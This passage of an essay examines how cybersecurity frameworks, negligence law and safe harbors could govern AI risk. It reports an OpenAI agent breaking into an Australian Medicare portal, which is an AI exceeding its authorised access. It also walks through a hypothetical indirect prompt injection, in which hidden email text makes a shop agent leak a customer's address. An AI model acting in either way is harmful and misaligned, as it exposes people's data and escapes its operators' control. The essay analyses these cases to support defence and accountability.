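Shackelford has other sources of pressure in mind besides lawsuits. *Should Cybersecurity Be a Human Right?* (2017) pairs due diligence with integrated reporting, in which a company reports on matters such as security and sustainability alongside its financial results. "Cyber Silent Spring", which he wrote with Andrea Bonime-Blanc, Martin McCrory and Angie Raymond, adds trustmarks, labels that show buyers whether a connected device meets a standard. The article, whose title alludes to Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, is about informing both investors and consumers.

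Better information could help, because poor security now does companies little harm in the market. Shackelford and colleagues cite a study by Makridis of 43 companies in which the largest breaches hurt a company's reputation, while the average breach was associated with a stronger brand, perhaps because it put the company's name in the news. A label would at least let a shopper compare two baby monitors before buying one, but it would describe each product only as it was when it was tested. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, a label will go out of date sooner unless the maker has to keep fixing the product.

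Insurers can demand more security from firms than shoppers do. About half of the Indiana respondents had cyber insurance, and 48 percent of those said their insurer required security measures, most often staff training or automatic updates. So insurers had set security rules for roughly a quarter of the sample without any new law.

Insurance is less help to victims, however, if the insurer can refuse to pay. Property and cyber policies commonly exclude acts of war, and Shackelford's article "Wargames" (2021) is about what that exclusion means for cybersecurity. The problem became urgent after the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the American government blamed on Russia. Insurers cited war exclusions when they refused claims from the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and insurers have since written exclusions aimed more directly at attacks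 by states. A company that thinks it is covered may now have to wait until someone identifies the attacker, and the wait would be longer if AI agents ran the attack for an unknown government.

### What directors owe

Besides the company's duties to outsiders, directors owe duties to the company itself, which shareholders can sue to enforce. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the duty of oversight requires directors to set up systems that report serious risks to them and to pay attention to the reports. This duty dates from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Shareholders must show bad faith, for example that directors made no real effort to set up such a system or knowingly ignored its warnings. Most of these suits fail because bad judgment is not enough.

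One shareholder suit that survived followed the deaths of three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let it go ahead because the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream. Shareholders have had less success with suits over cybersecurity. After intruders used SolarWinds software to get into nine federal agencies and more than 100 firms, shareholders sued, saying the full board had not discussed cyber risk for two years before the attack. A Delaware court dismissed their suit in 2022 because poor oversight alone did not prove bad faith.

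Corporate lawyers, though not Shackelford, now apply this doctrine to AI. They typically advise a board to decide whether AI is as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell. If it is, they recommend that a particular committee be responsible for AI, that managers regularly report incidents to that committee, and that the minutes show directors discussed them. Shackelford suggested in the HuffPost article that the CSF and guidance from bodies such as the National Association of Corporate Directors could help judges decide claims of negligence or breach of fiduciary duty after a data breach.

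Those two kinds of claim can have different outcomes. Directors who read every report and then chose the wrong safeguard may owe shareholders nothing, while the company still has to pay the customers it failed to protect. The duty of oversight can require a board to look at AI risks, but the level of safety it must reach has to come from the standard of reasonable care.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

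The American state laws that Shackelford studied would fit such a case poorly. They mostly bind organizations that hold personal information, so they would cover whoever ran the portal but not the developer of the agent that broke in. The rule between countries does not help much either, because it would apply only if the US government had known what the agent was doing. His human rights version of due diligence fits better, although he designed it before companies had agents like this one.

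Under that version, before giving an agent internet access, OpenAI should have assessed which outside systems the agent could reach and who might suffer if it entered them. Acting on the findings would mean limiting the agent to systems whose owners had agreed, and requiring a person's approval before it tried to get past a login. Tracking would mean keeping records of what the agent did and checking them often enough to notice a break-in quickly. Communicating would mean telling the portal's operator at once, so that the operator could close the gap and find out whether anyone else had used it.

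The delay until September compares poorly with the usual deadlines for reporting data breaches. Shackelford and colleagues found that state limits ranged from 30 days in Colorado to 90 in Connecticut, and that industry practice was moving toward 72 hours under European influence. If OpenAI knew in June, it failed to warn the people affected, but if it did not know until September, its monitoring missed an intrusion into a government health system for about three months.

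The breach's minor effects do not excuse much, because a cost-benefit test considers the harm a company could have foreseen rather than the harm that followed. An agent inside a health portal could have exposed patients' records. Directors of companies that release such agents have now also been warned. If a board still has no way of hearing about incidents like this one, it will find it harder to claim good faith after another.

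## Can cybersecurity frameworks serve as a model for managing AI risk?

Cybersecurity frameworks are a good model for organizing AI risk management, such as deciding who is responsible for a system, what to test and what to do when it fails. They are much less help in deciding how safe the system has to be. Shackelford hoped a framework could do both, and thought NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) might become the standard of care that legislators had not managed to write.

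### How voluntary guidance could become law

Congress had failed to pass a law protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, so in 2013 President Obama issued an executive order that started work on the CSF. As Shackelford, Russell and Haut (2016) recount in *Bottoms Up*, hundreds of people from business, civil society and government drafted and revised it over five meetings. The CSF gives companies a common language for describing their current security, choosing a target and tracking progress, but it does not tell them how much risk to accept. For technical details, it refers them to existing standards.

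In *Toward a Global Cybersecurity Standard of Care?* (2015), Shackelford, Andrew Proia, Brenton Martell and Amanda Craig observed that courts were already using negligence law to hold companies accountable for cyber attacks. The decisions were haphazard, partly because there was no agreed standard of good practice. They thought a respected framework could provide one, first for critical infrastructure and then for the private sector as a whole.

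Regulators could speed this up. In November 2013, before NIST had finished the CSF, the Federal Communications Commission and the telecommunications industry were already planning to use it to assess the sector's practices. Contracts can have the same effect by making the voluntary guidance mandatory, as when a hospital requires its billing company to follow the CSF. *Bottoms Up* also cites a security firm's post from February 2014, the month the CSF came out, which said some companies were being advised that the CSF was now the standard if a lawsuit ever questioned their security.

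The last route was adoption abroad. The 2015 article named the United Kingdom, India and, to a lesser extent, the European Union as places that favored voluntary rules and might adopt the CSF. Companies working in several countries would then face one global standard, even if no regulator acted.

*Bottoms Up* then compared policies in the United Kingdom, Italy, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia with the CSF, using official documents and interviews. Shackelford, Russell and Haut found a growing preference for building rules from the bottom up. They hoped that similar national practices would eventually produce customary international law, which binds states because they follow it consistently and regard it as an obligation. But they conceded that no country had got the mix of rules exactly right, since attacks were still common everywhere. Countries can agree on a framework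 that doesn't work very well. One critic they cite, Robert Gyenes, thought a voluntary framework was unworkable and the government had to "crack the whip".

### What became of the prediction

Much of this came true in the United States, though mostly because governments acted. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in 2017, and state safe-harbor laws for data breaches also accept it. *The Global Uptake of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (Wolff, Lerner and colleagues, 2016) called the framework a useful baseline standard of care, particularly for organizations that are subject to American regulators.

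Courts have provided less support. In a 2013 case against the payment processor Global Payments, a federal court in Georgia was reluctant to derive a legal duty from data security standards. The Federal Trade Commission's staff wrote in 2016 that the CSF fitted the agency's approach to data security, but that there was no such thing as "complying" with it, because it is not a checklist. A company can adopt every heading in the CSF and still meet only a low target it set for itself, which makes the framework awkward to use as a legal test.

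The global part of the prediction did worse. Foreign governments took an interest, and by 2019 the CSF was available in Japanese, Italian, Hebrew, Spanish and Arabic, with a Portuguese version announced, according to Federal News Network's *US cybersecurity standards reaching global audiences*. But translations don't show that anyone follows the framework. The European Union passed binding security rules for essential services in 2016 and strengthened them in 2022, with fines of up to 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU got its common standard through legislation, which the 2015 article had expressed hope might prove unnecessary.

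### One attack, two frameworks

The CSF's counterpart for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST issued in 2023. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide (Witte, 2026), lists six functions in CSF 2.0: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF has four: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking complaint that contains instructions, in invisible text, to reply with another customer's home address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts to follow.

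| Framework | Function | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Govern | Decide who answers for the agent and what security its supplier must provide |
| CSF 2.0 | Identify | List the records and tools the agent can reach |
| CSF 2.0 | Protect | Let the agent open only the records of the customer it is helping |
| CSF 2.0 | Detect | Watch for unusual lookups and refunds |
| CSF 2.0 | Respond | Switch the agent off, save its logs and warn affected customers |
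| CSF 2.0 | Recover | Reverse false refunds and restart the service safely |
| AI RMF | Govern | Set rules for the use of AI and train staff in them |
| AI RMF | Map | Work out what the agent is for, whom it could harm and whether the shop needs it |
| AI RMF | Measure | Send test emails with hidden instructions and count how often the agent obeys |
| AI RMF | Manage | Decide whether the results justify using the agent, and keep checking after launch |

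The best precaution here is the old one of limiting access. If the agent cannot open other customers' records, it cannot leak them, whatever an attacker writes. This supports Shackelford's instinct that much of cybersecurity practice carries over to AI. The AI RMF also covers the decision before launch, including whether to use an agent at all.

The CSF helps little when an AI system fails without an attacker. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal found it liable for negligent misrepresentation. The AI RMF covers errors like the chatbot's because it addresses reliability, safety and fairness as well as security.

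That wider scope makes its results harder to measure. A break-in at the shop's order database is a fairly definite event, because somebody got in without permission. But the misled agent had permission to read orders and send emails, so its logs may look normal. Even a low failure rate in testing can leave the shop exposed. Suppose the agent obeys hidden instructions in 2 of 1,000 test emails. If an attacker sends 1,000 such emails, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. A real attacker would also learn from failed attempts and try tricks that the shop never tested. The AI RMF has organizations document the risks they cannot measure, but a court can't tell from that record whether the shop was careful enough.

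### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun to extend the CSF to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). A profile sets priorities among the CSF's outcomes for a particular setting. This one has three areas, which NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart. For the shop, Secure would include protecting the agent from hidden instructions, Defend would include using AI to spot suspicious refunds, and Thwart would include preparing for attacks that criminals carry out with AI.

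Megas and colleagues do not intend the Profile to replace other frameworks. They describe the AI RMF as covering the responsible use of AI broadly and referring readers to the CSF, among other tools, for security. So NIST treats the CSF as one component of managing AI risk rather than a model for all of it, which is probably the right role.

Progress has been slow. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held a workshop that month, followed by three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not published the full public draft. The project has a new name because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among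 federal agencies*.

The delay matters because AI changes quickly. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) recorded the Profile's stability over time as one of the main themes in their *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Ten years passed between the first version of the CSF and version 2.0, with one modest update in between. Guidance on AI agents would not last nearly that long. NIST only released its draft taxonomy of attacks on agents (2026) in November and is accepting comments until December 18.

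Even so, lawyers are already predicting for the new Profile what Shackelford predicted for an earlier document. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* tells clients that the Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

If it does, it will burden the shop more than the company that built the model. The shop can restrict what its agent reaches, but it cannot retrain the model to be harder to fool. It could demand better security in the contract, as a large bank might, but a small shop has little bargaining power with a leading AI developer. Developers can use NIST's guidance too, but they don't have to. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and to describe how they incorporate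 national and international standards. Those requirements don't address smaller harms such as a leaked home address.

### Legal credit for following the AI RMF

Texas gives companies some legal protection for following NIST's AI guidance. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, bans several uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the AI RMF's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

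Colorado's AI act of 2024 was more ambitious. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the AI RMF or an equivalent. But the legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, so only the Texas defense was available for at least the first half of that year.

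The Texas credit has limited value. Most of the act's bans on private companies apply only to intentional conduct, so the shop would not break them by carelessly leaking an address. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the customer whose address leaked cannot sue under it. A company that fears private lawsuits has much more reason to care about Ohio's safe harbor for data breaches.

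Both states also face a problem that the Federal Trade Commission's staff noticed in 2016, which is that NIST wrote its frameworks for each organization to adapt and set no pass mark. A defense for "substantial" compliance, like the safe harbors for data breaches, rewards companies for what they can document. The shop could produce a policy, a list of possible harms and a report on its test emails without limiting what the agent can open. Reviewers would learn more by trying to fool the agent themselves than by reading these documents, but the Texas defense does not require a company to bring in outside testers.

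The idea of AI safe harbors is older than these laws. In "Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?" (2022), Shackelford and colleagues note that India's 2018 AI strategy proposed a negligence standard, with protection for companies that took suitable steps to monitor, test and improve their products. They compare this proposal to Ohio's law.

### Common ground in national AI strategies

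In that article, Shackelford tried to find out whether countries were converging on AI norms, much as *Bottoms Up* had looked for convergence on cybersecurity. He and his co-authors examined more than forty national strategies and ran 27 of them, one document per country, through a word counter. These ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words. The researchers left out regional strategies, such as the European Union's, and countries that had announced plans but published no document.

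They listed keywords for seven themes: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centered design and public benefit. They treated the number of matches as a rough sign of what a strategy emphasized. Public benefit and accountability had far more matches than the other five. They concluded that countries were converging on certain principles, above all using AI for the public good.

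The counts only weakly support this conclusion. The accountability list has more than thirty terms, including common ones such as "law", "model" and "organization", while the list for human-centered design has seven. A longer list of more common words will produce more matches regardless of a government's priorities. Many matches also had little to do with the theme. "Public" often appeared in "public sector", and most of Japan's score for human-centered design came from the phrase "human resources". The authors acknowledge these problems and supplement the counts with a close reading of the texts.

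That reading shows more disagreement. Nearly every strategy discussed security, but China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to provide it, while France and Canada warned that doing so could lead to mass surveillance. Finland's strategy acknowledged that nobody had yet specified what principles such as transparency meant in practice. A framework like the AI RMF partly addresses that problem by turning principles into tasks, but countries that use "security" to describe opposite policies are unlikely to assign the same tasks.

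In the article, Shackelford and his co-authors are also skeptical about the cybersecurity precedent. More than seventy states had published cybersecurity strategies by April 2020, yet they say the effects of such efforts remain unclear. They wonder whether separate strategies for AI and cybersecurity make sense, since policymakers who write a new plan for each technology will always be reacting to the latest one. They suggest that a single strategy for data and internet governance might work better. NIST's practice of linking its frameworks to one another is a modest step toward this.

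### Learning from failures

Frameworks would improve faster if somebody found out which precautions had failed and why. Shackelford and Austin Brady address this problem in *Is It Time for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board?* (2018). Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a crash, publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot punish anyone, and plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence, though they can use many of its investigators' factual findings. Companies therefore have less reason to hide what went wrong. The arrangement is in some tension with Shackelford's reliance on negligence suits, since the clearest account of a company's mistakes would be inadmissible.

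The United States then tried something similar when President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. The board began work the next year, with officials and private experts as members. Biden had directed it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead. Its most forceful report, in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

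Unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, the Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and it existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. An AI board would need statutory authority, especially if its first cases involved companies with political connections.

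AI failures may be easier to investigate than plane crashes in one way, because investigators could give the shop's agent the same email a thousand times and see how often it leaks the address. They would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and its logs, and the shop and the developer might each hold only some of these. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that a May meeting of more than 400 people identified areas for further work that included evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The meeting covered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, which is the scope an AI board would need.

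There would also be far too many incidents for a board to investigate them all. It could limit itself to those that caused or nearly caused serious harm, but it would first have to learn about them. California's law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents mainly in terms of catastrophic risks, so most problems with ordinary agents would not be covered.

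Incidents that cross borders, like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent, would be even harder to investigate. In aviation, under rules that implement the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the plane may send a representative. No equivalent rules exist for AI agents, so a board in Canberra would have no established way to work with investigators in the country where the agent was built.
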